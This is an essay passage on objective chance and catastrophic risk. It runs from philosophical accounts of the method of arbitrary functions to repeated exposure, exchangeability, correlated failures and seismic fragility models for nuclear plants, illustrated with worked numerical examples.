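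P(red) ≈ Σ r·f_k·w_k = r·Σ f_k·w_k = r,

because the probabilities of all the intervals add up to 1. The density has dropped out. A gentle croupier and a vigorous one both get red about half the time, as does one whose speeds have two separate peaks, as long as the density is nearly flat across neighbouring bands. Strevens calls this kind of density macroperiodic.

The condition matters because someone who could keep every spin between 600 and 601.6 degrees per second would always get black. Hopf and others noted that the bands become narrower at higher speeds, so in the limit of infinite speed any density will do. But Gallow points out that a wheel spinning at close to the speed of light would set off a thermonuclear reaction before the pointer settled on a colour. Real croupiers spin slowly, and Strevens doubts that what happens at speeds nobody reaches is relevant to them.

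### Where the starting conditions come from

The method replaces a question about the probability of red with one about initial speeds. If the speeds themselves need chances, the original problem largely remains. Philosophers have tried to avoid this problem in several ways.

Rosenthal explores the idea that the structure of the starting conditions is enough. On this "range" view, an outcome A has probability p if

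μ(I ∩ S_A) / μ(I) ≈ p

for every interval I of starting conditions that is not too small. S_A is the set of starting conditions that lead to A, and μ measures length, or volume if there are several conditions. The definition doesn't mention a distribution of speeds. It has to exclude very small intervals, because an interval inside a single band contains only one colour.

Rosenthal raises two difficulties for his own proposal. The first is that the speeds might reliably cluster in the red bands, and the definition would then give the wrong answer. He replies that a stable pattern must have a cause, so we should include the cause in the description and start the analysis earlier. With a thrown die, though, that might mean going back from the moment it leaves the hand to the state of the gambler's whole body, which he admits would be embarrassing. The second difficulty is the choice of units.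 We could measure speed on a distorted scale that stretches the red bands and shrinks the black ones, and so get any strike ratio we like. The best reply is that standard physical quantities give the simplest laws, so choosing them is not arbitrary. Rosenthal leaves open whether this works.

Strevens supplements the dynamics with facts about frequencies. An outcome has what he calls a microconstant probability if the dynamics are microconstant, the actual starting conditions in nearly all long series of trials are macroperiodic, and this pattern is robust. The pattern is robust if the starting conditions would very likely have been macroperiodic in further series too, or in the same series under somewhat different circumstances. For a coin, he attributes the robustness to human physiology. Nearly any state a person might be in before a series of tosses, with nearly any timing, leads to a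 smooth spread of spin speeds.

Strevens's definition would be circular if "very likely" itself referred to a chance, so he takes the phrase to mean that the claim holds in nearly all of the closest possible worlds, and suggests 95% as a threshold. This reading also blocks a frequentist reply. If the urn that gave 9,000 reds in 10,000 draws went on to give 250 in the next 500, the overall frequency would still be 88%, so a frequentist could say that the chance had hardly changed. Strevens's test concerns only the 500 new draws, and in most of the closest worlds about half of those are red. Rosenthal objects that the test requires a way of measuring sets of possible worlds, and that anyone who needs such a measure has not yet found the chancemakers. Strevens answers that ordinary measures of time and distance fit how people use "likely", and that people use the word this way without assuming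 any physical probabilities.

Gallow instead starts with the credences about speed that it would be reasonable to have before seeing any evidence, and combines them with the true dynamics. Without evidence, it would be unreasonable to strongly favour one speed over another that is almost the same. This rules out densities with a spike in every red band, but the speeds needn't all be equally likely. The resulting chances depend on what it is reasonable to believe, not on what anybody actually believes. With a few further assumptions about rationality, Gallow derives a version of the Principal Principle.

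On his account, one event can have several chances. Suppose a slot machine runs on a pseudo-random generator and pays out when the number lies between 0.222 and 0.223. If we consider only how the seed determines the result, the chance of a payout on the 300th pull is about 1 in 1,000. But suppose the owners rolled a die to choose among six seeds, exactly one of which produces a payout on that pull. Relative to the die roll, the chance is 1/6. Someone who knows all this should be 1/6 confident of a payout, because the information about the six seeds is inadmissible for the smaller chance. Among 6,000 such machines, one should expect about 1,000 payouts on that pull, not 6. The difference would matter a great deal if the machines did something dangerous instead of paying out.

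de Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, argues that the dynamics do not make the probabilities objective in any of these accounts. The method is a mathematical theorem about a probability function over initial speeds. If that function describes frequencies, the result is about frequencies, and if it describes someone's credences, the result is about credences. Nor do the dynamics create a correct credence. She compares the wheel to an urn of six numbered balls in which the odd ones are white. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in each odd ball should have a credence of 0.3 in white, but nothing in the urn moves. The constraint comes from a general rule against having two different credences in the same state of affairs.

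She accepts that the wheel's probabilities are robust, but denies that robustness is a kind of objectivity, because a chaotic system's properties are objective even though they depend very sensitively on how it starts. She also shows that the probability of red can't be one half for every way of grouping spins. If the group contains only one spin, all the probability lies on its actual speed, so the outcome is certain.

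Rosenthal considers a similar objection, "probabilities in—probabilities out". He replies that the wheel gives the same probability for all ordinary distributions, so we need not suppose that nature follows any particular one. Strevens can reply that his inputs are facts about frequencies, not probabilities, and Gallow agrees that we can't learn anything about the nature of chance from the mathematics alone. De Canson seems right that something about the inputs has to come from outside the dynamics. But the wheel requires very little outside information, and people who disagree about the croupier's habits can still agree on a probability of one half. Her urn is much more sensitive to the inputs, since raising the credence in each odd ball from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the credence in white from 0.3 to 0.6.

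### One threshold instead of many bands

A single sharp threshold behaves like the urn. Suppose the starting condition x follows a normal distribution with mean 0, and catastrophe occurs whenever x is greater than 1. On a wheel, by contrast, the same x would determine the colour, in alternating red and black bands 0.1 wide.

| Distribution of x | Catastrophe (x > 1) | Red on the wheel |
| --- | --- | --- |
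| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 2.3% | 50% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 15.9% | 50% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 30.9% | 50% |
| Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5 | 15.9% | 50% |
| Uniform from −0.87 to 0.87 | 0% | about 50% |

The probability of red is one half in every row, while the probability of catastrophe ranges from 0 to almost a third. Even the mean and standard deviation of x don't determine the probability of catastrophe. The uniform distribution in the last row shares both with the normal distribution in the first, but it never reaches the threshold. Someone would need very fine control over x to move the probability of red noticeably away from one half. If x has a standard deviation of 0.05 and is centred on the middle of a red band, the wheel lands on red about 68% of the time.

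A case with a single threshold at 1 is not microconstant, because every small interval below 1 is entirely safe and every small interval above 1 is entirely catastrophic. The intervals have no common proportion of catastrophic values to serve as a strike ratio, so the range view does not define a chance of catastrophe here. The proportion of the whole range that lies above the threshold can't be used instead, because it depends on which range we choose. It is 25% for a range from −2 to 2 and 40% for a range from −5 to 5.

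Gallow's definition covers only microconstant dynamics. For other cases, he suggests that we may only be able to say for certain that the chance lies in some rather wide interval. If all three normal distributions with mean 0 were reasonable before any evidence, that interval would span at least 2.3% to 30.9%, which is too wide to be much help to someone deciding whether to stand there.

Strevens's account is less strict. A catastrophe beyond one threshold has no microconstant probability, but it can have what he calls a derived probability if the starting conditions have a physical probability distribution. His example is a trickster who controls the spin of a wheel well enough to get red 75% of the time. Red then has no microconstant probability, but it may have a derived one of about 75%, from the distribution of the trickster's spin speeds. The windy-day walker's 2.3% could likewise derive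 from a physical distribution of gusts. The cliff only determines which gusts are fatal, so whether the 2.3% is an objective chance depends entirely on whether the gusts have such a distribution.

### What the chance requires

These accounts disagree about what chance is, but together they suggest three requirements for a claim like "the chance of catastrophe here is 2%".

- **There is a defined type of trial.** The slot machine has a different chance depending on whether we start from the seed or from the die roll. "Here" has to specify what counts as another case of the same kind.
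- **Something in the world produces the variation.** It could be a stochastic law, meaning a law of nature that is itself probabilistic, or a stable distribution of real starting conditions. With a wheel, almost any smooth distribution will do. With one threshold, we need the actual distribution, including the part beyond the threshold.
- **The figure supports claims about further trials.** If the trials had continued, or had happened under slightly different circumstances, about 2% would very likely have ended in catastrophe. This rules out lucky runs and coincidences.

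On Schaffer's view, only a stochastic law can give rise to a chance between 0 and 1. The other accounts are more permissive, and a stable distribution seems good enough for engineering purposes. A chance can exist without anyone knowing it, but estimating it requires evidence about the relevant part of the distribution.

The requirement about further trials separates the walker's two cases. If 1,000 more people walked along the 1 m line on the windy day, about 23 of them would fall. On the still day, as with the hiking club, either all of them would fall or none would. The still-day 2.3% could still be a chance for a different type of trial. If the mapmaker's errors vary from cliff to cliff with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, someone who keeps picking new cliffs from the atlas and walks 1 m from each drawn edge will be beyond the real edge about 2.3% of the time. That frequency is a property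 of the atlas, and it does not make a fall from any particular cliff a matter of chance.

### When the chance is also smooth

A real chance of a fall can still jump at a particular distance from the edge. Suppose a faulty valve beside the path has a 50% chance of releasing a blast of air that pushes the walker exactly 0.8 m towards the edge. The chance of a fall is then 50% when the walker is less than 0.8 m from the edge and zero when the walker is farther away.

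Smoothness also requires the push to have a bounded density. When the walker moves from distance d to distance d′, the chance of a fall changes by the probability that the push lies between the two. If the density of the push never exceeds M, the change is at most M·|d − d′|, so M serves as a Lipschitz constant. For the windy-day gusts, M is 0.8 per metre, as before. The blast from the valve always has the same strength, so it has no density and no such bound exists.

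The distribution also has to change gradually from place to place. Suppose a wall shelters part of the path, so that gusts have a standard deviation of 0.25 m behind the wall and 0.5 m beyond it. For someone 1 m from the edge, the chance of a fall rises from 0.003% to 2.3% in one step as they leave the shelter. The chance jumps even though the wind is random in both places and its density is bounded.

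The chance also depends on what we hold fixed. The walker's chance varies smoothly with distance because we let the gusts vary. If we also fix the exact gust, the outcome is certain again, and the curve has a step where the distance equals the push. So in a deterministic world, a chance can be smooth only if the description behind it leaves something out. For example, changing the speed by a couple of degrees per second flips the wheel's outcome, but the chance of red barely changes with the croupier's average speed.

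### A trigger, a fleet and a single event

A bomb explodes if a particular atom decays within the next hour, and the atom's half-life is 34.3 hours. The chance of an explosion is 1 − 2^(−1/34.3), or 2%. Lewis suggests radioactive decay for readers who doubt that a coin could have an exact chance. This example easily meets all the requirements. The trial is one hour of one such atom, and standard quantum theory supplies the stochastic law. That law applies equally to other atoms of the same kind, so it doesn't matter if nobody ever builds another bomb.

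Whether this chance is smooth depends on what we vary. Over t hours it is 1 − 2^(−t/34.3), which never rises by more than about 2 percentage points per hour. But if the blast has a sharp edge, a person's chance of being caught in it drops from 2% just inside the edge to zero just outside.

Gallow takes it as evident that the chance of an accident is higher at an intersection than at a roundabout. Suppose the vehicles in a fleet make 100,000 emergency stops in a year, and 2,300 of them end in a collision because the stopping distance was longer than the gap ahead. Each stop may be deterministic, with a sharp threshold between stopping in time and colliding. The trial is an emergency stop by one of these vehicles in ordinary traffic, and speeds, gaps, tyres and road surfaces vary from trial to trial. If the mix of these conditions is stable, another 100,000 stops would produce about 2,300 more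 collisions, and 2.3% is a reasonable candidate for the chance of a collision.

The 2.3% figure could change a lot if the company expands into a colder region, even if the vehicles stay the same. It also averages over stops with different risks. Suppose 10% of the stops happened on ice and 20% of those ended in a collision, compared with 0.33% of the rest. An insurer can use the 2.3% average, but a driver who sees ice should use 20%.

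The chance of a collision probably falls smoothly as the gap gets longer, since stopping distances vary continuously. But it may not change smoothly with speed. If the automatic brakes engage only above 30 km/h, the chance could jump at that speed.

A laboratory plans to start a new kind of machine once and then dismantle it. The machine will destroy the building if a certain material is weaker than a critical value, and the engineers put the probability of this at 2%. The material's strength is already fixed, and repeating the start under the same conditions would give the same result every time, so the 2% is not an objective chance of disaster. Rosenthal similarly holds that, in a deterministic setting, objective probabilities attach to types of process, and probabilities for single cases are epistemic.

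A wider type, such as "first starts of new machines", would include machines with little in common. Even if 2% of those starts had ended in disaster, that figure might be accidental and not reflect an objective chance.

An event can have an objective chance even if it happens only once. Strevens allows a version of his account in which a coin has a chance of landing heads even if people only ever toss coins twenty times, provided there were enough occasions when someone could have tossed one. The machine's only start could have a 2% chance of disaster if the danger came from surges in the power supply, and surges above the critical voltage occurred in 2% of comparable periods. When the danger comes from the unknown strength of the material, the engineers have no such chance to rely on and must decide based on their credence.

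## Repeated exposure, many copies and what survival shows

If a machine will start only once, a 2% risk of disaster is the same whether it comes from power surges or from an unknown material. The source matters when the machine will start again or there is a second machine.

### Three worlds with the same risk

Suppose a walker has to cross a ledge, and the assessed risk of a fatal fall on the next crossing is 1%. That estimate is consistent with at least three different situations.

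- In the windy world, every crossing brings a new gust, which has a 1% chance of being fatal.
- In the still world, there is no wind, but there is a 1% probability that the ledge is too weak to hold a person. If it is, anyone who steps on it falls. If not, everyone gets across every time.
- In the mixed world, there is a 10% probability that the ledge lies in a wind gap, where every crossing has a 10% chance of a fatal gust. Otherwise the ledge is sheltered and completely safe.

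The risk of a first crossing in the mixed world is 10% × 10%, so all three worlds start at 1%. They soon separate.

| | Windy | Still | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of a fall in 1 crossing | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Risk of a fall in 10 crossings | 9.6% | 1% | 6.5% |
| Risk of a fall in 100 crossings | 63% | 1% | 10% |
| Risk of the next crossing after 10 safe ones | 1% | 0 | 0.37% |
| Risk of the next crossing after 100 safe ones | 1% | 0 | about 3 in 10 million |

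In the windy world, the probability of getting across 100 times is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In the still world, every crossing has the same result, so 100 of them are no riskier than one. In the mixed world, a walker in a wind gap is almost certain to fall within 100 crossings, so the total risk is nearly 10%, the probability that the gap is there.

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. A ledge in a wind gap lets someone cross 100 times with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.0027%, while a sheltered ledge always does. After 100 safe crossings, the probability of a wind gap is therefore

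0.1 × 0.9^100 / (0.1 × 0.9^100 + 0.9) ≈ 3 in a million,

and the next crossing has a tenth of that risk. In the windy world, the same record changes nothing, because the walker already knew the chance and the next gust has nothing to do with the previous ones.

### What a safe record is worth

A walker who doesn't know which of the three worlds this is can still learn from safe crossings. If all three worlds seemed equally plausible at first, 100 safe crossings lower the probability of the windy world from 33% to 16%, because such a record is less likely there. The risk of the next crossing is then about 0.16%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the world is windy.

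The huge drop in the mixed world depends on the prior, which allows only chances of 0 and 10%. Suppose instead that the chance θ of a fatal gust can be anything from 0 to 1, with prior density 99(1 − θ)^98. Small chances are much more plausible than large ones under this prior, and the average is again 1%. The risk over 100 crossings is now about 50%, and 100 safe crossings only halve the risk of the next one, to 0.5%. The walker can rule out large chances fairly quickly, but 100 safe crossings would nearly always happen if the chance were well below 1%.

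*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on the safety of space habitats, gives a bound that doesn't need a prior. If E independent exposures pass without a catastrophe, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is −ln(0.05)/E, or about 3/E. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would have been below 5%. After 100 safe crossings, the bound is 3%, which is three times the true risk in the windy world. The bound falls to 1% after 300 safe crossings.

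This kind of evidence is unobtainable for very small risks. Aviation guidance sets probabilities of around one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic conditions. By the same rule, showing from experience alone that the risk is this low would take three billion flight-hours without a catastrophe. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* points out that aviation relies instead on calculated probabilities and qualitative assurance.

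The bound also requires the exposures to be independent. If 1,000 machines each run safely through one mild summer, the owner still doesn't know how a hard frost would affect them.

### A thousand copies

Copies of a machine raise the same issue as repeated use of one machine. Suppose a factory ships 1,000 machines of one design, each customer runs theirs once, and each machine has an assessed 1% risk of exploding. In the windy world, each machine has an independent 1% chance of exploding. In the still world, there is a 1% probability that the design has a fatal flaw. In the mixed world, there is a 10% probability that the design has a weakness, which gives each machine an independent 10% chance of exploding.

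| | Windy | Still | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of explosions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of no explosions | 0.004% | 99% | 90% |
| Typical number if there are any | about 10 | 1,000 | about 100 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 99 | 30 |

An insurer who looks only at the expected number would charge the same premium in all three worlds. In the windy world that would work well, since the number of explosions would usually be between 4 and 17. In the still world the insurer would most likely never pay a claim, but would have a 1% chance of having to pay all 1,000 at once.

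The factory can expect far fewer explosions if it runs the machines one at a time and stops for good after the first explosion. The expected number of explosions then equals the probability of at least one, which is almost 1 in the windy world, 0.1 in the mixed world and 0.01 in the still world. If all the machines start at once, the expected number is 10 in all three worlds. Running the machines in sequence helps most when they share the unknown, because each run then also tests the other machines.

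If the unknown differs from machine to machine, the pattern changes again. Take 1,000 pressure vessels, each with an independent 1% probability of a hidden crack that makes it burst at full load. About ten burst the first time, just as in the windy world. None burst the second time, whereas in the windy world about ten more would burst, and about 634 of the original 1,000 would have burst by the hundredth load. It therefore takes a second round to distinguish hidden cracks from fresh randomness. A fleet's failure rate can also fall over time without any machine getting safer, because the weak ones have already failed.

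### Exchangeability and de Finetti's mixture

In all three worlds, the crossings are exchangeable. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) defines a sequence of outcomes as exchangeable if reordering it does not change its joint probability. Someone who considers the crossings exchangeable therefore thinks that a fall on the third is as likely as a fall on the eighth. Independent crossings with the same chance of a fall are exchangeable, but as *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (2018) notes, so are many sequences that are not independent. The still world is an extreme example of dependence, because the outcome of the first crossing reveals the outcomes of all the others.

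De Finetti's theorem, which came up earlier in connection with coin tosses, covers all of them. Write 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for a safe outcome. If the sequence could go on for ever and is exchangeable, then the probability of any particular run of N outcomes with k catastrophes is

∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(N−k) dμ(θ),

where μ is a probability distribution over θ. *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) describes this as drawing the weight of a coin once and then flipping that coin repeatedly. The weight is the fixed unknown and the flips are the renewed randomness.

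The three worlds differ only in μ. In the windy world, μ puts all the probability on θ = 0.01. In the still world, it puts 99% on θ = 0 and 1% on θ = 1, and in the mixed world, 90% on θ = 0 and 10% on θ = 0.1. The risk of a single exposure is the mean of μ, which is 1% in all three worlds, so we can't infer from it how widely μ is spread.

The risk over n exposures depends on the spread of μ. The probability of surviving them all is the average of (1 − θ)^n over μ. For n above 1, the graph of (1 − θ)^n curves upwards, so its average is at least as high as its value at the mean of θ. Among all exchangeable sequences of this kind with a 1% risk per exposure, the windy world therefore has the highest risk of at least one catastrophe over repeated exposures, and the still world has the lowest. A planner who wrongly treats ignorance as renewed randomness will overestimate that risk.

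None of this makes θ a physical chance. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) stresses that de Finetti took exchangeability to express an agent's information, not a physical property of the sequence. In the example of an urn of unknown composition, the composition is fixed, though the agent doesn't know it, and nobody drew it at random. Likewise, the strength of the ledge in the still world was never a matter of chance, but the walker's beliefs have the same form as if someone had picked the ledge at random from 100 ledges, one of them weak.

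The requirement that the sequence could go on for ever matters because a finite sequence can behave differently. Suppose a box contains 100 ampoules, exactly one of them poisoned, and a patient takes them one after another. The outcomes are exchangeable and each ampoule has a 1% assessed risk, but the risk over all 100 is 100%. After 99 safe ampoules, the last is certain to be fatal. No distribution μ can reproduce this, because under any μ the risk of the next exposure stays the same or falls as the safe record grows. A 1% risk per exposure is therefore compatible with any risk from 1% to 100% over 100 exposures.

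Exchangeability also fails if the exposures change the thing at risk. A rope that has held ten falls may be weaker than a new one, and then surviving is a bad sign for the next fall. Nardin, Marelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalized Framework for Performance-Based Earthquake Engineering*, criticise the standard method in their field for assuming that a building returns to its undamaged state immediately after every earthquake and that past events have no influence on later ones. They instead let the building move between states of damage at rates that depend on its current state. Repairs can bring it back from any state except collapse.

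### Shared ignorance and backups

Dependence matters even more for systems with a backup. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if two machines both fail, and each has a 1% assessed risk of failure. The probability that both fail is 1 in 10,000 in the windy world, 1 in 1,000 in the mixed world and 1 in 100 in the still world, where the backup does not reduce the risk at all.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn about this dependence. They demonstrate it with two simple examples, one about a system of several parts and one about reliability over time, which match the two ways in which the three worlds differ. The parts can be dependent without affecting each other physically. If one of two machines of the same design fails, an engineer learns something about the design and has to raise the assessed risk of the other.

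Ellingwood (1994), in *Validation of Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessments of Nuclear Power Plants*, gives limits on how much dependence between failures can change the probability of an accident. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the accident, its probability lies between the largest of the individual probabilities and their sum. When failures tend to happen together, the probability moves towards the lower limit, so assuming independence overestimates the risk. If the accident requires all the failures, its probability lies between the product of the individual probabilities, which is the independent case, and the smallest of them. Dependence then raises the probability, so assuming independence underestimates the risk.

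The size of the effect varies widely. *Including Correlated Failure Modes in Seismic Fragility Analysis* (Salmon and Whittaker, 2015) considers a component that can fail in either of two ways, such as a battery rack that can lose its anchors or buckle. When the two failure modes had median capacities 5% apart and a correlation of 0.4, the component's failure probability was 5.69 in 100,000, about 31% higher than for the weaker mode alone. At a correlation of 0.9, it was only about 9% higher. Ellingwood treated the components of the Limerick nuclear plant as perfectly correlated and found almost no change in the results, because single failures dominated the accident sequences. The conclusion was that shared causes matter most in highly redundant systems built from very reliable parts.

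Suppose a system has two pumps and fails only when both are down. Each pump fails at a rate λ and takes an average time τ to repair. If the pumps fail independently, the system fails at a rate of about 2λ²τ, because a first failure occurs at rate 2λ and the other pump then fails during the repair with probability λτ. If each pump fails once every ten years and repairs take 0.01 years, the system fails about once in 5,000 years. But if one in 20 of each pump's failures comes from a shared defect that stops both at once, the system fails about once in 200 years. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* therefore does not count identical units as independent if they share a software defect or the same contamination.

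Shared randomness has the same effect on copies. A single gust can knock everyone off a ledge, and one earthquake shakes every component in a plant. The randomness is new at each exposure but the same for every copy, so we can't learn about the risk from a safe record, and a backup may still be useless because it can fail along with the original.

### When engineers average too early

Earthquake engineers use the term "ergodic" to distinguish renewed randomness from fixed unknowns. In *The Ergodicity Assumption in Performance-Based Engineering*, Beck, Bose and Rodrigues (2024) call a variable ergodic if its value changes from one load to the next, like the details of the ground motion. A non-ergodic variable, such as an error in the engineer's model of the building, keeps the same value for all loads.

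Engineers often average over both randomness and ignorance to get one annual failure rate, then calculate the risk over 50 years as if every year were independent. According to *On the ergodicity assumption in Performance-Based engineering* (Beck, Bosse and Rodrigues, 2022), this breaks the independence assumption, although earlier work found the errors negligible when annual collapse is rare.

Calculating risk from the average of the possible rates is more accurate for rare events. Suppose there is a 10% probability that a building collapses at a rate of 1 in 1,000 per year, and otherwise it never will. The average rate is 1 in 10,000 per year, which gives a 50-year risk of 0.499%, close to the correct figure of 0.488%. Now suppose the event is minor damage and the possible rate is once a year. The average rate is then once every ten years, which gives a 99.3% probability of some damage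 within 50 years, but the correct figure is 10%. Using the average rate therefore works as long as the total risk is small at every rate the engineer considers plausible. Beck and colleagues expect the problem to be more relevant for wind and everyday serviceability, where there are many more loads.

### The seismic fragility model for nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have had a way to keep the sources apart since the early 1980s, when, according to *Assessment of the lognormality assumption of seismic fragility curves using non-parametric representations* (2014), fragility curves first came into use. A component's capacity A is the ground acceleration at which it fails, in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Ni, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Seismic Fragility Analysis for Structures, Systems, and Components of Nuclear Power Plants*, write it as a product,

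A = A_m · ε_R · ε_U,

where A_m is the median capacity, ε_R stands for randomness and ε_U for uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Both factors have a lognormal distribution with median 1, and the standard deviations of their logarithms are β_R and β_U.

If ε_U were known, there would be one fragility curve, with a steepness that depends on β_R. Since it isn't, there is a family of curves, one for each confidence level q:

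p_q(a) = Φ([ln(a/A_m) + β_U·Φ⁻¹(q)] / β_R).

An engineer is 95% confident that the true failure probability at acceleration a is no higher than the 95% curve. The average of the whole family is the mean curve,

p(a) = Φ(ln(a/A_m) / β_C), where β_C = √(β_R² + β_U²).

This is the same merging of spreads as for the walker with both gusts and a bad map, except that it uses logarithms.

Take a component with A_m = 0.9 g, β_R = 0.2 and β_U = 0.35. Then β_C is √0.1625, or about 0.40.

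| Curve | Failure probability at 0.5 g | At 0.7 g | At 0.9 g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% confidence | practically 0 | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| 50% confidence | 0.16% | 10% | 50% |
| 95% confidence | 48% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Mean | 7.2% | 27% | 50% |

At 0.5 g the mean curve gives 7.2%, but the engineer's 90% range runs from practically zero to almost one half.

Engineers often summarise the family by one number, the "high confidence of low probability of failure" capacity, or HCLPF. This is the acceleration at which they are 95% confident that the failure probability is no more than about 5%:

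HCLPF = A_m · exp(−1.65(β_R + β_U)).

For this component it is 0.9 × exp(−0.9075), or about 0.36 g. Salmon and Whittaker note that this corresponds to a failure probability of about 1% on the mean curve. That leads to a second formula, A_m · exp(−2.33β_C), which gives 0.35 g here.

### The same mean curve from steps

If β_R is set to zero and β_U is raised to 0.403, β_C stays the same and each curve in the family becomes a step. The component survives every earthquake below its capacity and fails in every earthquake above it, but the engineer doesn't know where the step is. The mean curve is the same smooth curve as before. If instead β_U is zero and β_R is 0.403, the whole family collapses into that mean curve.

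The first HCLPF formula gives 0.46 g in both of these cases, so it doesn't distinguish them either. At that acceleration, one component has a 5% chance of failing in each earthquake, while the other has an assessed 5% chance of being certain to fail. The second formula still gives 0.35 g because it depends only on β_C. The two formulas agree when β_R and β_U are equal and differ most when one of them is zero.

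The split does change the risk over several earthquakes or several components. Suppose the component faces two earthquakes of 0.5 g, the first of which does no damage, and that ε_R takes a new value each time while ε_U stays fixed. For the last row, suppose that two identical components share ε_U but not ε_R.

| | Only randomness | β_R = 0.2, β_U = 0.35 | Only ignorance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
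| Failure in one earthquake | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Failure in at least one of two | 14% | 11% | 7.2% |
| Failure in the second, after surviving the first | 7.2% | 4.1% | 0 |
| Both of two identical components fail in one earthquake | 0.5% | 3.5% | 7.2% |

An analyst who had only the mean curve and assumed independence would get the figures in the first column. For the actual component, these figures somewhat overestimate the risk over two earthquakes and underestimate the risk of a double failure by a factor of almost seven.

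### What the split relies on

The numbers in the model come largely from judgement. Ellingwood says that the estimates always rest on limited data and professional opinion, and that often an expert can only suggest a lowest and a highest plausible capacity. If these are 0.6 g and 1.35 g, the median is their geometric mean, 0.9 g. When analysts have an estimate of β_R + β_U but no basis for dividing it, they can assume that β_U is four-thirds of β_R, roughly the average ratio in published studies. In such cases the split reflects a convention, so we shouldn't read much into the differences it produces between the columns above.

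Hwang, Reich and Shinozuka made this criticism early and bluntly in *Structural Reliability Analysis and Seismic Risk Assessment*, arguing that engineers used lognormal distributions purely for mathematical convenience, and that multiplying many subjective factors made the curves so sensitive to opinion that different teams could get considerably different results. The choice of distribution matters most at low accelerations, where there is the least evidence. When Ellingwood replaced the lognormal curves for Limerick with another standard shape, the Weibull distribution, the HCLPF fell by as much as a third and the mean probability of core damage roughly tripled.

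The model also puts all the ignorance into the median and treats β_R as known. Making β_R uncertain as well lowered the HCLPFs of the main accident sequences by about 18% and raised the core damage probabilities by about 30%. Setting β_U to zero, which removes the ignorance about fragility, raised the plant's HCLPF from 0.32 g to 0.54 g and halved the mean risk of core damage. But estimates of that risk still ranged from about 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000, because most of the uncertainty was about how often strong earthquakes occur.

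How much counts as randomness also depends on how engineers measure an earthquake, because two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can shake a component very differently. Ni and colleagues calculated the HCLPF of one heat exchanger using two standard descriptions of the shaking and got 0.26 g and 0.34 g. β_R therefore partly covers details of the shaking that a single number leaves out. A fuller description would remove some of this randomness from the curve, much as specifying the exact gust would for the walker.

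A more basic problem is that the split between β_R and β_U doesn't match the split between what changes with each earthquake and what is shared between copies. Ellingwood counts variation in material strength as inherent randomness, under β_R. But the strength of a component that has been in place for years changes little from one earthquake to the next, so it is non-ergodic by the definition of Beck and colleagues, and surviving one earthquake is some evidence of strength. β_U includes differences between similar components from different manufacturers, which the copies in a plant may not share. The part of β_R that comes from the earthquake itself, however, affects all components at once. My table of two earthquakes and two components therefore assumed a cleaner split than the model provides.

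Design and construction errors are the most obvious fixed unknowns that copies might share, and Ellingwood notes that fragility models had not included them systematically. Trial calculations with plausible errors changed the mean risk of core damage very little, but they covered only errors that an analyst can represent by adjusting a component's fragility.

Engineers disagree about how far to separate randomness from ignorance. Li and colleagues recommend different methods depending on the information available, including ranges of probabilities and models with two layers of probability. They want analysts to treat randomness and ignorance separately in every case, and warn that blending the two can seriously bias the results. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) argues that labelling and separating them in nested simulations can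 lead people to misread how much confidence the estimated probabilities deserve. Separating them is also laborious. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies review, found that handling uncertainty would take up much if not most of the work in one prominent procedure for assessing earthquake hazards.

The separation can also disappear at the last step, when a regulator sets a limit on the mean. Hashemi, Elkhoraibi and Gregor (2019), in *Explicit Incorporation of Uncertainties in Determination of Safe Shutdown Earthquake*, discuss an American design standard that limits the mean annual probability of unacceptable performance to 1 in 100,000 for the most safety-critical nuclear equipment. They object that this gives no explicit reward for learning more about a site, and that a cruder analysis sometimes leads to a weaker design requirement. They propose limiting the 84th percentile of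 the failure probability instead, which is typically 2.7 to 4.5 times the median. An owner who investigated the site more thoroughly could then design for a smaller earthquake than one who knew less.

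## Unknown thresholds and random hazards call for different caution

The walkers and machines in the last section repeatedly met the same danger in one place. People also approach dangers gradually, as when a town pumps its groundwater a little lower every year. How risky that is, and where it makes sense to stop, depends on whether the danger comes from a fixed but unknown threshold or from a new random draw at each step.

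### Ten metres in one step or a thousand

Suppose a sharp edge lies somewhere in the next 100 m, every position is equally likely, and a walker in fog wants to go 10 m. The walker falls if the edge is in those 10 m, so the risk is 10%. The number of steps makes no difference. With ten steps of 1 m, the first has a risk of 1 in 100, the second a risk of 1 in 99 for someone who survived the first, and so on. The probability of surviving all ten is

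99/100 × 98/99 × … × 90/91 = 90/100.

Now suppose the path has no edge, but rocks fall on it, more often further along. Each step takes one period, and a period that ends x metres along the path brings a new x/1000 chance of being killed by a rock.

| How the walker covers 10 m | Risk from the unknown edge | Risk from the rocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step of 10 m | 10% | 1% |
| 10 steps of 1 m | 10% | 5% |
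| 100 steps of 0.1 m | 10% | 40% |
| 1,000 steps of 1 cm | 10% | 99% |

In this example, taking smaller steps does not reduce the risk from the edge, and it greatly increases the risk from the rocks because a slower walker spends more periods exposed to them. A walker who stops at 10 m faces no further risk from the edge, but still has a 1% chance of being killed by the rocks every period.

Small steps do help against a fixed edge if there is a warning. Suppose the ground is cracked for the last 0.5 m before the edge, and the walker looks down after each step and turns back on seeing cracks. Steps of 0.1 m then remove the risk. With steps of 1 m, the walker jumps over the cracked strip half the time, so the risk is 5%. With a single 10 m leap, the risk is 9.5%.

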